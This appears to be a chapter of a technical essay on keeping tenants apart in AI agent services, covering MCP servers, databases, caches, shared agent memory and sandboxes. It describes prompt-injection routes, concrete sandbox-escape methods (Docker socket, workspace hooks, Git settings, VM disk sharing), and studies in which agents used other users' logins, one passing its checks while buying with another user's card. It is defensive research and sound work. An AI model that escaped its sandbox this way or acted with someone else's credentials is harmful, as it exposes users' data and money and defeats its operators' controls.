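Suppose a law firm and a hospital use the same project service, and its MCP server has a tool that searches tasks. If the tool takes the organisation's identifier as an argument, the model fills it in. The law firm's model could enter the hospital's identifier by mistake or because of a prompt injection, and the server would search the hospital's tasks unless it checked that the request was authorised for that organisation.

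The server should instead take the organisation from the access token that the user's application received at login. The model never writes this token, so nothing in the conversation can change it. If a user belongs to several organisations, the server can accept an argument that selects one, provided it checks that the login covers that organisation.

The server also has to keep each request attached to the right identity. Servers handle many requests at once, and a developer may store "the current user" in a variable that all the requests share. If the hospital's request arrives while the law firm's is still running, the rest of the law firm's search may run under the hospital's identity. This error rarely shows up when a developer tests alone.

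Record IDs need the same treatment. Langflow, a framework for building agents, let a logged-in user run another user's flow by supplying the flow's ID, which gave access to the data and credentials the flow used (CVE-2026-55255). According to openmatter, the security company Sysdig saw someone exploiting the flaw from 25 June 2026, apparently for money. On 7 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies three days to patch. It was the first entry on the list for an AI agent platform.

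Dify, another agent platform, had several such flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that callers could preview documents uploaded by other tenants. Users within one tenant could also get each other's files by attaching a file's identifier to their own request. An internal plugin service was reachable without a login and could trigger calls across tenants, so checking identity only at the public entry point wasn't enough.

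The same principle applies to any setting that security depends on. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, lets operators attach a credential to web requests and restrict it to approved host names. But AWS (2026) disclosed in July that the model could set the tool's proxy, the server that relays its requests (CVE-2026-18394). A manipulated model could choose a proxy controlled by an attacker, undermining the operator's restriction on where the credential could go.

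Taking the tenant from the login would have prevented the Asana incident if the server had been getting the organisation from the call or from leftover state. It would not have protected Writer's users, because the attacker would have presented a genuine login. It would not have protected ChatGPT's users either, because the server had read their logins correctly.

### Enforcement in the database

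A service may have hundreds of database queries, and a developer who forgets to filter one of them by organisation exposes every organisation's rows. Some databases can apply the filter themselves. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, this feature is called row-level security.

Each row in the tasks table stores its organisation's identifier. The developer gives the table a policy such as `org_id = current_setting('app.org_id')`. At the start of each request, the server sets `app.org_id` from the login. PostgreSQL then adds the condition to every query on that table, so a query for all tasks due this week returns only the law firm's tasks, even if the developer forgot to filter by organisation.

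The feature has two common pitfalls. First, by default, PostgreSQL doesn't apply the policies to the table's owner, and it never applies them to administrators, so a server that connects with one of those accounts gets no protection. Second, if the server sets the organisation for a whole connection and then returns the connection to a pool, the next request may inherit that setting. This would closely resemble the ChatGPT fault. Setting the organisation only for the current transaction (a group of queries that succeed or fail together) avoids the problem, because PostgreSQL discards the value when the transaction ends.

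The database can filter only the data it stores, and many services keep uploaded files, search indexes and caches elsewhere. Each of these needs its own check. Asana's exposed data included uploaded files, so a policy on database tables might have covered only part of it. The policy would also have failed if the server had identified the wrong user before setting the organisation. ChatGPT's misdirected replies came from a cache, where no database policy applied. In Writer's case, the database would have filtered the attacker's queries by the victim's organisation.

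A service can go further and give each tenant a separate database or even separate servers. This removes most opportunities to mix up tenants' data, but it costs more and slows upgrades, so services tend to reserve it for large or regulated customers.

### Owners in the cache

A cache stores the result of an earlier request under a key. If the project service uses the key `tasks:due-this-week`, every organisation sees the results cached for whichever one asked first. If the key includes the organisation, as in `law-firm:tasks:due-this-week`, the service finds nothing under the hospital's key and queries the database. When results depend on a person's permissions, the key must also include the user, or a cached answer about a confidential project could reach a colleague who has no access to it.

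Agent services have more to cache than ordinary websites do, because model calls are slow and expensive. A developer may store a model's answer and reuse it when someone asks a similar question. But employees at different companies might ask "What is overdue?", and each would need a different answer.

In the ChatGPT fault, the server requested the right key but received the reply to a different request, so better keys would not have prevented it. The check that OpenAI added afterwards catches this error. A server can store the owner's identifier with each cached entry and compare it with the requesting user's identifier after reading the entry. This adds almost no overhead and works regardless of why the wrong data arrived. Closing a connection after a cancelled request, so that no other request can use it, would remove the cause.

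### A separate web origin for previews

A browser identifies a page's origin by its protocol, host name and port. The same-origin policy stops content from one origin from reading or interacting with content from another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), a University of Washington paper, describes the policy as a key component of browser security. If a service displays a stranger's preview under its own origin, the policy doesn't separate that preview from the service's own content.

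Browsers attach cookies to requests automatically, and a site can set a cookie that also goes to all its subdomains. A preview at `preview.example.com` may therefore receive the login cookie for `example.com`, even though the two have different origins. For this reason, services that host untrusted content often put it on a separate domain. The W3C, which develops web standards, says the traditional behaviour of cookies has "consistently posed substantial security problems" for web applications.

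Writer could have prevented the exposure by using an origin that never receives the login cookie, because the preview service would have had no cookie to forward. Removing the cookie in the preview service would also have worked, but only as long as nobody later changed that code or added another service that forwarded requests. It is sensible to do both.

A preview may legitimately need the viewer's identity, for instance to show the viewer's own documents. *Sandbox isolation*, from the documentation of the internal-app platform Windmill, describes a way to provide it without the login cookie. A Windmill app runs its author's code in the browser of whoever opens it, so without isolation that code acts with the viewer's full permissions. With isolation on, apps built in the visual editor get a token that works only for that app, expires after 12 hours and cannot create further tokens. A malicious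 author who captured the token could do far less than with a login cookie. The setting is still at an early stage and off by default, though Windmill plans to change that.

Browsers with built-in agents weaken this control. The University of Washington researchers examined seven of them and found large differences in how the agents could interact with web pages. In the least restrictive ones, a successful prompt injection on a malicious page could make the agent steal content from another origin. The agent could read both pages even though the browser kept them separate.

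### Planted marker records

Each of the other controls prevents a particular kind of mistake, but a marker test checks for the leak itself, so it can catch one whose cause nobody anticipated.

A developer creates two fictitious tenants and gives each a few records containing a unique random string. An automated test then logs in as the first tenant, calls every tool, and searches the replies for the second tenant's string. It should search the raw tool results, because a model might leave the string out of its summary. The two tenants' requests also need to overlap, or the test will miss errors like the shared variable for the current user.

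The service can keep the markers in place after launch and scan outgoing data for them. If a marker appears in a response to a real customer, the service has a leak, and the scan identifies the response that contained it. This might have shortened the five weeks in which Asana's server was exposed, although a rare leak can affect many real records before one of the markers appears.

An ordinary test of this kind would have missed the ChatGPT bug. The bug appeared only when a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, and even then it usually produced an error. Finding it would have required running many requests at once for a long time and cancelling some at random.

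A test of Writer's previews would have needed a marker in the user's session cookie. The tester would give a fictitious user a recognisable cookie, open another tenant's preview as that user, and search everything the sandbox receives for the cookie's value. A test with markers only in documents and chats would have missed the flaw, because the preview service didn't leak those directly.

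## Shared memory that carries information between users

Asana, Writer and OpenAI all intended to keep their customers' data apart, but colleagues who share an agent often want it to carry information between them. If an analyst has spent an hour teaching an agent how the company's database works, her teammates don't want to teach it again. Developers therefore let agents keep notes from past work in a long-term memory and reuse them for other users. The software typically converts each note and each new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gives the model the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. A note that closely matches a request can still be private to another user, or true only for the user whose request led to it.

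Shared memory can do harm through leakage, where one user learns what another told the agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent keeps a shared "playbook". One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent writes her preferred methods into the playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarise the playbook, perhaps accurately, and reveal her unpublished work.

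Shared memory can also cause contamination, where something one user told the agent makes another user's answer wrong. The second user may learn nothing confidential and may never find out that a colleague's request contributed to the error. Unlike a leak, which mainly harms the person who supplied the information, contamination harms the person who asks later, and controls that prevent leaks may not prevent it.

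### "Count patients last year"

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies contamination among users who all mean well. In its main example, user A asks an agent to count last year's patients in a hospital database and gets the right answer, 0. User B asks the same question but adds that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers 2, which is right for B, and stores the exchange. User C then asks exactly what A asked, and the agent answers 2. C meant the calendar year, so the right answer is still 0, but the number 2 wouldn't look wrong to C.

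The researchers describe such an agent with a write function, a read function and the agent itself. Let S be the shared state, which is everything the agent has kept from earlier work. After user u makes a request x and the agent responds with an answer y and actions a, the write function W produces a new state:

S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

When a later user v makes a request x′, the read function R selects part of the state, and the agent f works from the request and that selection:

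answer and actions = f(v, x′, R(S, v, x′))

To test for contamination, the researchers run the later request once with the clean state S and once with S⁺, which also contains the earlier exchange. In the example, C's question gives 0 with S and 2 with S⁺. The two runs differ only in B's exchange, so, apart from some randomness in the model, B's exchange caused the error.

The researchers tested two systems, both using GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query clinical databases, and its memory stores past questions along with the background knowledge and code used to answer them. They ran it on MIMIC-III and eICU, two databases of intensive care records. MURMUR simulates a workspace in the chat app Slack, where the agent sees the full history of everyone's requests.

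The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack. Each convention made sense for the user who introduced it. They paired it with up to three related tasks from the system's original test set, and kept only tasks that the agent solved correctly when the convention was absent. They ran every pair three times. The table gives the share of runs in which the convention changed the later user's result:

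| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Handling of data | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedure | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

"Last year" is a convention about the meaning of a term. In a case about data handling, one user wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard, and a later user who asked for a count got "nonzero" instead of 1. In a case about procedure, one user wanted the most frequent medical procedures ranked by number of unique patients, and the agent did the same for a colleague who wanted every occurrence counted. Conventions about data handling did little damage in Slack, where the output is mostly plain text and an extra line at the end of a summary rarely makes it wrong.

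On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, which look the same as correct ones. On MIMIC-III, 41% were runs that produced no answer. The MIMIC-III database has a more complicated structure, so code altered by another user's convention crashed more often. A missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong one because the user knows that something went wrong.

The experiment shows that ordinary requests can contaminate later answers when the agent retrieves them, but its rates don't measure how often this happens in a real office. The researchers chose conventions that would produce a checkable error and later questions that closely resembled the earlier ones. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, and the agent retrieved four for each question, so it was almost certain to retrieve the contaminating one. In a store with thousands of notes, that entry might rarely come up. Some of the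 figures also rest on few runs. Each type of convention in Slack had three examples, which allows at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might ask which year the user means.

### Cleaning entries before storage

One remedy is to remove local conventions before they enter the shared memory. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each exchange before the agent stored it. GPT-4o was supposed to keep the task, the facts and the solution steps, and to drop anything that reflected one user's preferences. If it couldn't separate the two, the agent stored nothing.

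On Slack, cleaning the memory cut contamination from 57% to 6%. Slack memory contains only conversation, so once the rewriter deletes the sentence stating a convention, the agent has nothing left to imitate. Cleaning worked less well for EHRAgent, where contamination fell from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

The difference comes from the stored code. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent wrote code that subtracted the smallest reading from the largest, although the question called for the last reading minus the first. The rewriter removed the user's remark from the question but left the code unchanged. When a later user asked for the change, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1. Cleaning arguably made the entry harder to inspect, because it deleted the only visible hint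 that the code did something unusual.

A convention such as rounding is a single function call, which a tool that examined the code could find and remove. Counting by unique patients, however, can affect which tables the code joins, in what order, and how it combines the results, so there may be no single line to delete. After cleaning, contamination from procedures fell only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

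The rate also depends on how much the agent relies on stored code. For conventions about data handling, cleaning brought the rate down to 7% on eICU but only to 47% on MIMIC-III, even though the conventions were similar. More than half of the MIMIC-III queries combine three or more tables, which makes them hard to write from scratch, so the agent copied old queries more often.

The researchers suggest fixing this by storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code each time, but they did not test it. This loses some of the memory's benefit, and the model may get a difficult query wrong without an example to copy. For calculations that many people need, it seems better for someone to review one version of the code and publish it as a tool with explicit options, such as "calendar year" or "past 12 months".

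### Three ways to block a leak

Leakage depends mainly on whose entries the agent can retrieve. In *MemLeak*, Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with synthetic users of one agent service. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), they traced disclosure between users to pooled retrieval, where the agent searches a single store of everyone's entries and gets back someone else's. Three controls each blocked this path: a separate partition for each user, a filter on ownership, and an ownership check on the search results.

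The survey also states the rule that all three controls are meant to enforce. If a person π sends a query q to a memory M, the read function may return only entries that π is allowed to see:

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

Here scope(m) is the set of people who may currently read entry m. A hosted service checks whether the customer requesting a record owns it, but a scope can include a whole team, so the rule suits memory that colleagues share on purpose.

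**Partitioned storage** gives each user a separate store, so a search run for Bob can't return Alice's entries. It is the hardest of the three to get wrong, because even an unfiltered query exposes only one person's data. Partitions can also help within one person's memory, for instance by keeping health notes out of work emails. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* found that dividing a user's memory into fixed subject areas reduced leakage between areas in six of seven models.

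**An ownership filter** keeps everyone's entries in one store, labels each with its owner, and searches only those with the right label. The developer has to apply it on every route into the memory, and at the right level. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a production memory service where one route checked only the tenant. The researchers tried to read 164 entries outside the requesting agent's scope by identifier, and the service returned all of them. Searches by meaning leaked in 72 of 164 cases and missed 4 of 28 entries that the agent was entitled to, so similarity did not reliably separate permitted entries from forbidden ones.

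A filter must also cover changes to memory. In *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, the database command that approves a pending memory must match the agent's identifier as well as the memory's. Someone who learns the identifier of another agent's memory therefore can't approve, reject or merge it. Every refusal looks the same, so it doesn't reveal whether the memory exists. But all human operators of the review interface share one access token, so the filter doesn't separate them from one another.

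**A check on what the search returns** runs last, just before the text reaches the model. It resembles the owner check that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's cache. The check can only remove entries, so if a search of the pooled store returns five notes that all belong to other people, the agent gets nothing, even if the user's own note ranked sixth. A filter inside the search avoids this problem, so the check makes more sense as a second layer.

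This leaves open how to handle summaries. Agents often condense several old notes into one, and if the notes came from Alice and Bob, the summary has no single owner. The safe scope is the set of people who may read both original notes, scope(m₁) ∩ scope(m₂), which could be empty. The survey likewise calls for a separate check on the entries that went into a summary.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) had already extracted stored records from agents with suitably worded questions, and noted that isolating users and sessions would limit such attacks. At the time, agent frameworks had no standard way to do this.

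### Who decides what is private

A filter relies on each entry's scope, and in a shared memory a model often assigns it when writing the entry. *AIM* (2026), a design for memory shared by several users and agents, labels each memory private or public. This is an attractive compromise between one pool and many separate stores, but even a filter that works correctly will let through a private memory mislabelled as public.

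*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for judgements of this kind. The benchmark relies on contextual integrity, the idea that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the setting and the people involved. Each piece of information has two labels, one for whether it is appropriate to the task and one for which users may have it. For example, an agent planning a team's shifts needs to know that Maria is away on Thursday, and everyone on the team may know that too. The medical reason for her absence is irrelevant to the plan, and perhaps only her manager may know it.

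PiSAs tests for leaks in the agents' outputs, in the messages they send each other, and in shared memory. It also compares different ways of connecting the agents and organising their memory. Better designs helped, but the models' judgement remained the main limitation. Even state-of-the-art models did not reliably filter out inappropriate content or limit information to the users entitled to it. This counts against any design where a model alone decides what goes into a shared store.

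Much of the leakage happens before the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios and found a leakage rate of 68.8% in the messages between agents. An audit of only the outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations. A private fact in one of these messages has not necessarily reached a person, but an agent may well save it to memory, and it can then appear in a user's answer weeks later.

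*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a way to follow a fact along that route. The researchers give each simulated user a set of private facts and put them in the agent's working directory under neutral names, such as a half-filled loan application in a file called `form.txt`. They then record whether the agent opens the file, whether the fact appears in the text from which the agent writes its memories, and whether it ends up in that user's memory store or someone else's. The privacy labels come from people's survey responses and differ between users, who may, for example, disagree strongly about whether colleagues should know their politics. A model therefore can't pass by learning one list of sensitive subjects.

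### Other people's passwords

A shared memory can also contain logins, in which case an agent might do more than reveal them. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied what happens when an agent working for Bob retrieves a note with Alice's password. If it logs in as Alice, it becomes a confused deputy, although nobody has attacked anything. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and separated three events: another user's credential reaches the model's input (exposure), the agent acts with it (use), and the other user's account changes. For the accounts they audited, the probabilities multiply:

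P(change) = P(exposure) × P(use | exposure) × P(change | use)

When one store held 763 past logins from all users and five notes were retrieved per task, another user's credential appeared for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. This figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 variants of the store and the search. Only partitioning the store by user eliminated the exposure.

The agents rarely used what they found, however, so measuring exposure alone would have greatly overstated the danger of this memory. DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs with the latter wording.

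To find out when agents do misuse a login, the researchers built a deliberately bad case. They took a memory that held the user's own credentials and replaced one of them with another user's, so the agent had a single, wrong candidate for that app. Then they varied only the wording. A "record" lists the credential under a heading that presents it as the current user's. A "note" mentions an earlier session that logged in with it. The table shows in how many of 35 runs each model acted in the other person's account:

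| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner's name added at the end | Note, no owner | Note naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

By design, every Sonnet run with an unlabelled record was exposed to the other person's login. Of these 35 runs, 31 used the login, and 15 of those changed the other person's account. That is about 43% of all 35 runs, the highest rate of any model. The audit didn't count runs that only read someone's mail, so the total harm was greater.

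The last two columns differ only in the owner's name. Across these tasks and an earlier set, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Three of the seven models hardly ever acted on the note when it didn't name the owner, so the effect comes from the other four. Putting the name in brackets at the end of a record worked much less reliably, and so did a general rule. Instructing the agents to use only the requester's credentials reduced Sonnet's misuse of unlabelled records only from 31 to 25 runs.

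The owner's name has to be correct. When the memory wrongly listed Bob as the owner of Alice's login, DeepSeek used the login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19, even in the note format. The software should take the owner from the authenticated session when it writes the note. Guessing the owner later doesn't work well. A language model with a list of users identified the owners of 69% of the unnamed notes, but none where the username was a phone number. A filter based on such guesses stopped the misuse but left the memory empty for at least 44 of 60 tasks, because most of the retrieved notes belonged to other people.

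Ordinary tests of whether an agent completes its task can miss these failures. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's login. In one of them, DeepSeek bought a pair of earbuds with the other user's saved card, sent them to her saved address, and passed all nine tests.

The stress test shows how models react to one kind of bad memory but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in real systems. When the researchers put the user's own credential next to the other user's record, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to 0 for Sonnet. In a separate simulation of a shop's customer service, which requires authentication before the agent acts, other customers' records turned up in 86 of 115 tasks but had no measurable effect.

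There also seems to be little reason to keep passwords in an agent's memory. In AppWorld, the agent could always look up the current user's password through a proper channel, and remembering it neither improved the agent's success rate nor made the tasks cheaper. A shared memory could record that a task needs a Gmail login, while the login itself stays in a password store that checks who is requesting it.

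### Shared or separate stores

Separate stores prevent both leakage and contamination between users, as long as the software opens the right store, but each user's agent starts with an empty memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested ShareMem, a system that combines the experience of many users but retrieves personal preferences only from the user it is serving. Sharing worked better than a memory limited to one user, particularly when that user had no relevant experience. But a larger shared pool did not necessarily help, and neither did wider access to other users' preferences.

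This weakens the case for pooling everything. The benefit seems to come from reusable guidance, such as how the tables in a database fit together, while the harm in the other experiments came from sharing individual users' definitions, private facts and logins. Nobody has measured both in the same working team, but the results fit a design where each user has a private store by default and a smaller shared store holds entries that somebody has chosen to publish. B's definition of "last year" would stay in B's private store, as would the crystallographer's methods in hers until she released them.

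Publishing takes effort, and busy people may approve whatever the agent proposes. A model can suggest entries and clean up their wording, but given what PiSAs found, it shouldn't make the final decision about private material.

Even a carefully guarded shared store can contaminate answers. If B's definition did get in, an ownership filter would let C read it, because C is entitled to. The entry needs to state when it applies, for example that B defined "last year" this way for one report. Yang and colleagues suggest recording which user, task and scope an entry came from and checking it again before reusing it for someone else. The results on credentials are somewhat encouraging, since most models took into account a name next to a login. But a label may work less well for a counting rule, which doesn't obviously belong to anyone the way a login does.

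Shared entries are also hard to delete completely. If the crystallographer asks the agent to forget her methods, copies may survive in summaries, search indexes and other people's notes. The survey on long-term memory security describes LinEra, a system that records the sources of each derived memory and makes that memory unreadable when someone deletes one of them. How much other information is lost depends on how the agent wrote its notes. When the agent summarised whole conversations, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it wrote notes on four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

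## Sandboxes undone by programs outside them

A note in shared memory can spoil a colleague's answer because the agent reuses it without checking where it came from. Similarly, a file in an agent's workspace can affect the host if a program outside the sandbox later acts on it. The sandbox may be working as designed, as Writer's was when the company's preview service passed login cookies into it. A sandbox's own settings can also leave it open from the start.

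### Directories shared with OpenClaw's container

A container normally has no access to the host's files. The program that starts the container can have Docker mount a host directory inside it, which is called a bind mount. OpenClaw's operators can list such directories in the sandbox settings.

OpenClaw used to pass this list of bind mounts to Docker without checking it. Suwansathit and colleagues include bind mounts among the settings that pass from agents' tool calls to the Docker daemon, the background process that creates and runs containers. They count 39 advisories at this boundary, 2 critical and 14 high-severity, and conclude that OpenClaw never enforced the sandbox's isolation itself, so its strength depended on how Docker was configured.

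The worst thing to share is the Docker socket, a special file through which programs send requests to the daemon. On a standard Linux installation, the daemon has administrator rights and will, on request, start a new container with access to any part of the disk. A sandboxed process that can reach the socket can therefore escape by requesting such a container.

Passing on the list unchecked is safe only if whoever writes it understands this. An operator may share the socket for an innocent reason, such as letting the agent build containers. The operator may not even have written the setting, since a manipulated model used to be able to change some of OpenClaw's settings.

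OpenClaw's developers responded by adding a validation module of about 200 lines. It compares each requested directory with a list of forbidden host paths and refuses any match. The list includes system directories such as `/etc`, `/proc` and `/dev`, as well as the usual locations of the Docker socket.

This deals with the worst case and inconveniences few people, because hardly anyone needs to share `/proc` with an agent. But a list of forbidden paths protects only what someone thought to include. Docker's socket is in a different place when Docker runs without administrator rights, and similar programs such as Podman have their own sockets. People keep private keys and browser profiles in their home directories, whose names differ between machines. The check must also reject any directory that contains a forbidden one, since sharing `/` shares everything below it.

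A list of permitted paths avoids most of this, and OpenClaw's developers take that approach with the settings an agent may change. If a future version of Docker added a second socket in an unlisted directory, a list of forbidden paths would let an operator share it, and the mistake might go unnoticed until someone exploited it. A list of permitted paths would block this, and an operator who needed the directory would complain. In one version of Anthropic's desktop app, administrators can list the folders that users may attach to a session, according to the company's *Local access* page. The entries still have to be narrow, because permitting a whole home folder also permits the private keys in it.

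OpenClaw's developers may have chosen a forbidden list because a permitted list would have broken many existing installations, each with its own layout. OpenClaw could also use both lists, permitting only the workspace by default, letting operators add directories, and keeping the forbidden list to catch dangerous additions.

### Seven findings in four coding agents

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published seven ways in which coding agents could get past their sandboxes. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, summarise the findings, which affected Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity:

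| Product | What undid the sandbox | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent could modify | Fixed |
| Cursor | The Git extension acted on settings stored under an unexpected name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks defined in the workspace ran without a sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The host ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
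| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything it did not forbid | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Codex CLI | A command approved by name could have side effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach the Docker socket | Fixed |

In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file inside its workspace, as it was allowed to do, and a program outside the sandbox later ran or followed it.

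Many Python projects contain their own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor's Python extension looks for these copies so that it can work with the project, and it ran them outside the sandbox. The agent was allowed to change files in the project, including the interpreter, so it could get its own code run outside the sandbox. Finding and running these interpreters was reasonable when only the developer could have put them there.

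The Git finding involved another incomplete blocklist. Git stores a project's history and settings in a directory usually called `.git`, and some of those settings name helper programs for Git to run. Cursor's sandbox protected the directory only under that name, but Git also accepts others. The agent could therefore put settings in a directory with a different name, and Cursor's Git extension would act on them outside the sandbox.

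The remaining two files held commands for the host to run automatically. Cursor ran hooks from a configuration directory in the workspace. A hook is a command that runs when a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session. Antigravity could run a task file from the workspace even in its Secure Mode. Such a file may take effect long after the agent has finished, when the user has little reason to connect the effect to the agent.

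Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports of related flaws in Claude Code, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which code ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a hook defined in a downloaded repository at startup, before asking the user anything. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read a project's configuration only after the user accepts. This protects users who decline to trust a hostile repository, but not against files that the agent itself writes after the user has accepted.

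### Permitted lists that were too broad

Codex CLI's flaw was in its list of permitted commands, which it ran without asking because their names suggested that they only read data. One was `git show`, which normally displays a past change but can do more when given some arguments. Codex ignored the arguments. OpenClaw has had many similar problems. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 of its advisories to the component that decides which commands may run, and trace this concentration to the assumption that the text of a command reliably shows what the command is.

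Anthropic made a comparable mistake with network addresses in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to function. A third party showed that a malicious file in the workspace could supply someone else's API key and get Claude to upload the user's files to that person's account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, not which account would receive the data. Anthropic fixed this by letting a request through only if it carries the token issued to that session.

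The protection a permitted list gives therefore depends on how specific its entries are. Adding "Git" or "Anthropic's API" approves all of the many operations that entry covers.

The Docker socket also caused trouble in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. These products restricted what the agent's own process could do, but developers' machines often run Docker. The agent could send Docker requests through the socket, which was already within reach without anyone sharing it by mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that package managers, cloud command-line tools and local databases can create the same problem.

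### How the vendors responded

Pillar lists all the Cursor and Codex findings as fixed, and the researchers received a bounty for a high-severity `git show` bug in Codex. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. It reasoned that an attack through the sandbox profile would require social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. Cohen and colleagues list no fixed version for either Antigravity bug.

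A severity rating should reflect such conditions, so Google's position isn't unreasonable. But the condition Google relies on is fairly normal for coding agents. People use them on unfamiliar repositories all the time, and the agents routinely read documentation, bug reports and code comments written by strangers.

Pillar's researchers conclude that a sandbox alone isn't enough, and the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells software that monitors agents' files on developers' machines. But the fixes from other vendors are decent evidence that the findings are real.

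### Output from a sandbox stays untrusted

These cases all break the rule that every program outside a sandbox must treat anything a sandboxed process can write, or send to another program, as untrusted input, even after the agent has finished.

The formula for subagents carries over with small changes. Let P(s) again be the permissions of a sandboxed session s, and let T(s) be the set of outside programs that run, load or obey something that s can write or send. The session's actual reach is then at most

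P(s) ∪ P(q₁) ∪ P(q₂) ∪ …

for all the programs q in T(s). Just as a parent can use its child's permissions, an agent can use an editor extension's permissions by writing a file that the extension runs. The formula gives an upper limit because many programs do very little with what they read. A program that only displays a text file adds almost nothing to the agent's reach, while an extension that executes the file adds everything the user's account can do.

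Developers can make T(s) smaller by stopping the agent from writing to sensitive files, such as hooks and Git settings. This is worth doing, but it needs a list of them, and Cursor's experience with `.git` shows how such a list can fail. Running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent is more robust, because it also covers files nobody has thought of. Cohen and colleagues recommend this where possible, which it isn't always, since a developer may want an extension to use the network or files elsewhere on the disk.

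They also recommend asking the user whenever an agent creates or changes something that the host will run automatically. These prompts are useful only if they are rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

Another recommendation is to track whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. An editor could then run the user's hooks and refuse the agent's. The record would have to cover every write from inside the sandbox, because an agent can create files through build scripts as well as its file tool, and can alter files the user wrote.

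Under this rule, a person or a check must approve an agent's code before it runs with more authority than the agent had. The code doesn't have to stay in the sandbox forever, since a coding agent's main product is code that somebody will eventually run. A developer who reads the changes and tests them inside the sandbox has given that approval. Merely opening the project in an editor doesn't count as approval, though in several of these products it could have been enough to run the code with that greater authority.

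### A Mac's whole disk in a virtual machine

Claude Cowork's sandbox on the Mac was a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which generally isolates programs more strongly than a container does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and code written by Claude ran in the virtual machine (the guest), while the agent loop ran on the Mac itself (the host) and handled file operations in the folders the user had connected.

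On 23 July 2026 the company Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, a way to escape this virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) quotes Oren Yomtov, the company's principal security researcher, on the test. The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent one short message, and the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. It could reach whatever the logged-in user could, including cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other machines.

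According to the researchers, Cowork gave the guest read and write access to the Mac's entire disk, at a location that only root, the guest's administrator account, could open. Each session ran as an ordinary guest user, so it normally saw only the connected folders. This protection depended on sessions never becoming root, but a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, allowed them to do so. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at nearly 8 out of 10.

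The agent didn't have to break Apple's virtualisation software, because the files were already inside the guest.

Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 macOS users running local sessions were exposed. It may well be that none were harmed. The security company SOCRadar found no confirmed exploitation outside the researchers' test on their own Mac, and it notes that the attack chain needs a vulnerable guest kernel as well as the shared disk.

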